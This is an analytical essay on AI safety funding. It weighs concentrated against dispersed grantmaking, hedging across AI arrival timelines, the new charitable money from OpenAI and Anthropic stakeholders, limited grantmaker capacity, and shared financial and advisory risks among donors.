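Suppose a field can fund quick work, such as protections for existing models, or slow work, such as training people who won't lead projects for several years. If AI arrives soon, quick work is worth 8 with half of the field's money and 10 with all of it, while slow work is worth nothing. If AI arrives late, the values are reversed. (Real projects are rarely this one-sided.) A field that splits its money evenly gets 8 either way. A field that puts everything into quick work gets 10 if AI arrives soon and nothing otherwise, so it does better on average only when the chance of an early arrival is above 80%.

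A funder that thinks early arrival is 70% likely should still split the money, because the second half of the money adds little to work that is already well funded. If it treats the more likely date as certain, it gets 7 on average and risks getting nothing. A dominant funder that did this would spread one forecasting error across most of the field. Grantees might all spend their reserves, abandon long projects and hire for short-term work, then run out of money at the same time if AI took longer to arrive. Too much confidence in a late date would be just as bad, since the field might still be training people when it needed finished work.

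Coefficient Giving tries not to plan around a single AI timeline. Its Short Timelines Special Projects team looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to *Claire Zabel*, its profile of the team's leader. Its other AI teams are organized by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates, and it considers most of its work worthwhile even if timelines are long. This arrangement is sensible, but the same leaders still decide how to divide staff and money between short and long timelines, and they now expect transformative AI sooner than they once did.

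Several funders would hedge without a central plan if they expected different AI timelines. But if they all read the same forecasts and talk to the same AI company employees, adding more funders would do little to correct a shared mistake. In that case, one funder that reserved a fixed share of its budget for long timelines would protect the field better than five that all moved to short ones.

### When short timelines favour each side

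Shorter timelines favour concentrated funding when researchers already know most of what the field needs and only have to get it funded quickly. Coefficient's advantage would be greatest if the best projects cost tens of millions, the main approaches were already known, and no other funder could act fast enough. The case would be stronger still if Coefficient paid teams to test rival approaches at the same time. Waiting for a dozen donors to agree could then waste scarce time.

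Short timelines favour dispersed decisions when nobody knows which approach will work and useful projects are cheap enough for several people to fund independently. A dominant funder then has less time to discover a mistake, while regrantors can support alternatives almost immediately. Shorter timelines are a poor reason to give up a second opinion on projects that could do serious harm, whoever funds them. Faster learning and more funders can also only help so much. If AI arrives before the first tests finish, the field will have to rely on whatever its funders had already chosen to support, as Zollman's fastest networks relied on early choices when they settled too soon on the wrong answer.

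## Does the argument survive new money?

Much of the case for a dominant funder depends on money being scarce. If only Coefficient Giving can quickly pay for a $160 million institute, its opinion matters more than anyone else's. But the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and staff now hold or have promised charitable assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. Even a small part of that would change who funds AI safety, though very little has reached the field so far.

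### From pledges to grants

The best-known estimate is by Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. She assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion.
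- Anthropic's employees had set aside shares for charity, which she put at about $60 billion.

That comes to $370 billion. If the donors give away 10% of it each year, their annual giving will be $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the donors give 15%, the figure is about $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds to $100 billion. Both figures cover donations to all causes.

The 10% payout rate is a guess. Ransohoff notes that American foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average, while donor-advised funds pay out 20–25%. (A donor-advised fund is an account that gives donors a tax deduction now and lets them choose the charities later.) If the OpenAI Foundation paid out only 5% and everyone else paid out 10%, the total would drop to $26 billion. She also calls her figures target spending, because donors will fall short of them if they can't find enough projects they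 like.

Anthropic has since gone public, selling shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. At that price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same shares at $79 billion, using the latest private price.

In October the company also committed 5% of its shares to a new pool, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with another 2% at the board's discretion each time its value rises by half. If we add this fund to Ransohoff's three pools and use the $83 price for all the Anthropic shares, the total is about $470 billion, or $47 billion a year at her 10% rate.

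| Pool | Value on paper | What has to happen before it becomes grants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion in May 2026 | The foundation already makes grants, but its shares have no public market |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders must keep a promise that isn't legally binding, and wait up to a year to sell |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares, with the company's match | About $66 billion | Most staff must wait until spring 2027, then choose charities |
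| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The company must decide how to run the fund and when to spend |

OpenAI's valuation is less certain because its shares don't trade publicly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is seeking new investment at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the target of at least $1.4 trillion it had in September. At the new target, the foundation's 26% would be worth $325 billion, if investors accept the price and the new shares don't reduce the foundation's stake.

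Anthropic's donors can't sell much yet. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most holders face restrictions of up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though both could end sooner depending on the timing of quarterly results. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even after the restrictions end, employees can leave shares in a donor-advised fund indefinitely.

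These companies have so far given or committed much less, and little of it is for AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million from Anthropic to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This gift is the closest to AI safety, but it is political spending rather than charity.

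The OpenAI Foundation is further along. It granted another $50 million to 163 community organisations in October, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Its AI resilience programme had announced about $130 million by the summer, but that programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may give it very little. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and its main example of what the fund might do is help workers who lose out to AI. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share of the new money could make a large difference. Existing funders expected to give it about $1.8 billion in 2026, and new donors could match that by giving 5% of Ransohoff's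 lower estimate.

### The largest funder's share in 2026

The expected $1.8 billion comes from Manifund's count, which in the summer of 2026 included estimates of what each funder would give that year.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
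| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| All others listed | $67M | 12% | $93M | 5% |

Coefficient's share falls by 16 percentage points, while the amount it gives more than doubles. The sum of squared shares, the measure of concentration used earlier for correlated errors, falls from 0.54 to 0.37, which is between the values for two and three equal funders.

If Coefficient left the field, the other funders would have to multiply their giving by 2.3 to replace it, compared with 3.6 in 2025. That is an improvement, but they would have to find an extra $1 billion instead of $409 million, and many more salaries would be at stake.

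Several of these estimates are uncertain. The Longview figure is based on the assumption that it would direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first, and some of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million will go to projects that most people wouldn't call AI safety. If Longview directed nothing more after June and only half of the foundation's money counted, Coefficient would still have 67%. So the evidence that concentration fell in 2026 is weaker than it looks in the table. The change could be much larger in 2027, when Anthropic's employees can sell shares.

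### Thirty to sixty people

Grantmakers have to decide where all this money goes. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. When he included leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs, he got 70 to 90.

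Even so, each person has a lot of money to place. Dividing the 2025 total among 30 to 60 people gives $9–19 million each, and the 2026 total gives $30–60 million each. If new donors doubled the field's money again and nobody hired anyone, each person would have to place $60–120 million a year.

The burden isn't evenly spread either. By Manifund's count, Coefficient has 70 people working on AI safety, including managers and others who don't investigate grants, or about $14 million per person. Longview has 13, or $27 million each. The OpenAI Foundation, the newest large funder, had two people on AI resilience in the summer, or $125 million each. It may have hired more since, but it began with far more money per person than the other two.

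At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals rejected or left waiting, even though they seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to look at them properly. Coefficient's technical safety team reported that when it tripled its staff in about a year, its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, and it judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. If that judgement is right, the team had lacked staff rather than good projects to fund. But the team was judging its own grants, and both it and Hazell were encouraging people to apply for grantmaking jobs.

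A funder can also cope by making bigger grants. A $100 million grant takes more work than a $1 million grant, but nowhere near a hundred times more. This is probably part of how Coefficient has grown so fast. But if money grows faster than staff, funders will prefer organisations that can absorb a lot of it at once. A student who needs $40,000 for an odd idea could then find it harder to get funded in a rich field than in a poor one, unless somebody runs a separate programme for small grants.

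### Can Coefficient keep doubling?

Jack Lewars doubts that the largest funder can grow as fast as the new money. If it could, donors might give through it. His rough rule is that no large organisation can more than double its grants in a year, so Coefficient and GiveWell together couldn't go much above $2.8 billion in 2026. He points out that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its current level of spending.

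Coefficient's work on AI safety has broken this rule. By its own count, its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025, but even on Manifund's figures, Coefficient's giving would grow about 2.4 times in 2026.

That doesn't quite refute Lewars, because he was writing about whole organisations. By Manifund's count, AI safety made up about 40% of Coefficient's giving in 2025. If giving to its other causes had stayed level, its total would have grown by only about 60% in 2026, despite the huge increase for AI safety. An organisation can expand one department very quickly by using managers, lawyers and a payment system it already has, but it can't expand all its departments this way at once.

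Commitments also grow faster than the work they fund. Coefficient counts a three-year grant in full when it awards it, but the grantee spends the money over three years. A group that grows from ten people to fifty still has to find, train and house forty people.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If its giving to AI safety doubled annually for two more years, it would reach about $4 billion a year. That would be enough if new donors want to spend a few billion dollars on the field, but not if they want to spend $10 billion.

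### More donors, the same advisers

New donors could leave the field's decisions as concentrated as before. The first large group will be employees of Anthropic, where about half of the 5,300 staff take part in the company's donation programme. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that participants have pledged $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a share price of $95. The pledges and match together average almost $29 million per participant, but early employees probably hold most of it, so a typical participant will have much less.

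Someone with that much to give, a demanding job and no staff will probably ask for advice. Coefficient and Longview already offer it. According to KSL, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, which had to replace its lost Good Ventures money, thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than those with donors. If other charities think the same, they will write their plans for the advisers.

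Suppose new donors add $1.8 billion to the field, and half of that money follows Coefficient's recommendations. Coefficient's own grants would then be only 28% of the total, but its staff would have chosen where 53% went. That share would be only three points lower than in 2026, so measuring concentration by whose money was granted would greatly overstate how much it had fallen.

Each founder, by contrast, could pay for a full team. An equal split of their pledges would give each founder $16 billion. A founder who gave away 10% of that a year would give $1.6 billion, and a tenth of this for AI safety would be $160 million, almost as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024. If ten expert grantmakers cost $5 million a year, including their offices and support staff, they would take up about 3% of the founder's AI safety budget, so the cost of expertise is no reason to rely on one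 funder at this scale.

Experts would be hard to find. Seven teams of ten would need 70 people, more than Hazell estimates are doing the job now. Poaching from Coefficient and training outsiders have the drawbacks Lewars concedes. The founders could also hire researchers and people who have run organisations, but then the groups they want to fund would lose some of their best staff. A good plan would combine all three approaches, and might give a few researchers their own budgets while the new teams learn.

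The order in which people can sell therefore matters. Most employees can sell by about May 2027, but the founders may have to wait until November to sell most of their shares. Money from employees, who need advice, will arrive before money from founders, who could build institutions. Decisions may stay concentrated for the first year or two even if they spread out later, and those could be the years that matter most if AI timelines are short. The founders know roughly when they can sell, so they could hire and train grantmakers beforehand, but those jobs would depend on a revocable pledge and a share price.

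### Are the new donors independent?

A donor can be independent of Coefficient but still tied to the AI companies. Opponents of concentration should want donors who are independent of both, and the new money seems more independent of Coefficient than of the companies.

The new donors have fortunes of their own and can back things that Good Ventures won't, but many of them share some of Coefficient's assumptions. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that Coefficient also draws many of its ideas from. Staff also move between funders. Hazell left Coefficient for Astralis, and the OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient. A few moves like these are normal in any small profession and spread useful experience, but they also make funders more likely to share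 blind spots.

The ties to AI companies are more worrying. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company they own together. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to use those votes. The founders could therefore help control Anthropic while funding an organisation that tests its models. The Public Benefit Fund has even closer ties, since Anthropic owns it outright. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary." Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does.

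If a campaign won a law that slowed AI development, and Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth as a result, the founders' pledges would lose $22 billion. A donor who cares only about safety might accept that loss, but few people have ever funded a campaign that would cost their other charities so much, and the donor would also be working against the plans of friends and colleagues. Research that makes models more reliable would cause no such loss and may even raise the share price. The new donors will therefore probably favour technical research over efforts to restrict the companies.

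Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is some evidence against this, since the safeguards that group supports could limit what Anthropic does. But it is only one gift, and a company can support modest rules it could easily follow while opposing stricter ones. We will know more when the founders and employees have made a few hundred grants.

Funders whose wealth comes from elsewhere will become more important as the new money arrives, even if their share of funding shrinks. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for SFF, for example, include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits on AI and off-switches. Coefficient is a less clear case. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

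The new funders also share a financial risk. The Anthropic pools in the table above contain about 3 billion shares, so each one-dollar fall in the share price removes about $3 billion, more than all the AI safety grants expected in 2026. Between the first trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November, the price fell from $111.50 to $87.64, which reduced the value of these pools by about $72 billion. Most of the donors couldn't have sold in those three days, and nobody had planned grants around the opening price. But if the field had ten new funders and AI shares crashed in 2028, most of those funders could cut back at the same time, probably including OpenAI's foundation.

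This is different from the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, whose donor's fortune rested on fraud. Anthropic publishes accounts, and its shares have a market price. A donor could reduce the danger a good deal by selling some shares each year and putting the money in ordinary investments. Grantees could protect themselves by waiting to hire until they receive the money they were pledged.

### What abundance changes

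More money makes it less important to choose well among a field's existing proposals. Suppose there are ten proposals, each costing $10 million, with values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. An expert funds the best ones, and a novice picks at random.

| Budget | Value of the expert's choices | Average value of the novice's choices | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 27 | 16.5 | 64% |
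| $80 million | 52 | 44 | 18% |
| $100 million | 55 | 55 | None |

The expert is just as good at every budget, but as the budget grows, there are fewer proposals to reject. The same is true when a few projects account for most of the value. A brilliant proposal is less likely to go unfunded if several rich funders see it, so unusual ideas depend less on one committed funder. Duplication also does less damage, because the second donor's money would otherwise have gone to a weaker project. Coefficient would also no longer be the only possible source of a $160 million grant.

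But the example assumes all ten proposals do some good. Suppose two of them would do serious harm. The novice has a 30% chance of funding each of these with a budget of $30 million, and an 80% chance with $80 million. When a field has little money, many bad projects go unfunded even though nobody has noticed they are bad.

Money also attracts dishonest applicants. Hazell met some, though he found that most applicants were honest, and more will come once people hear that a field has billions to spend. New donors will have trouble telling them apart from serious newcomers. So the claims that outsiders judge badly and that experience with past grantees is valuable look stronger when outsiders hold a lot of the money.

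Active grantmaking gains the most from new money. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 67 Coefficients or 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, and concludes that good organisations are scarcer than money by orders of magnitude. Once funders have paid for the good proposals they receive, they can do more only by finding people to start new projects. That is a reason to want many active grantmakers, but they needn't all work for the same funder. Grantmakers at different funders would sometimes pursue the same founder, though a shared list of searches could mostly prevent this.

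The need to prevent harmful grants also grows with more funders, and a single funder would help if donors would accept one. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five independent funders would approve a project worth −1. With fifteen, about the most large funders Lewars expects, the chance is 93%. Coefficient's refusal wouldn't stop such a project when fourteen others could fund it. If the new donors want protection against the most optimistic among them, they will have to agree on a shared check for dangerous projects before they start making grants.
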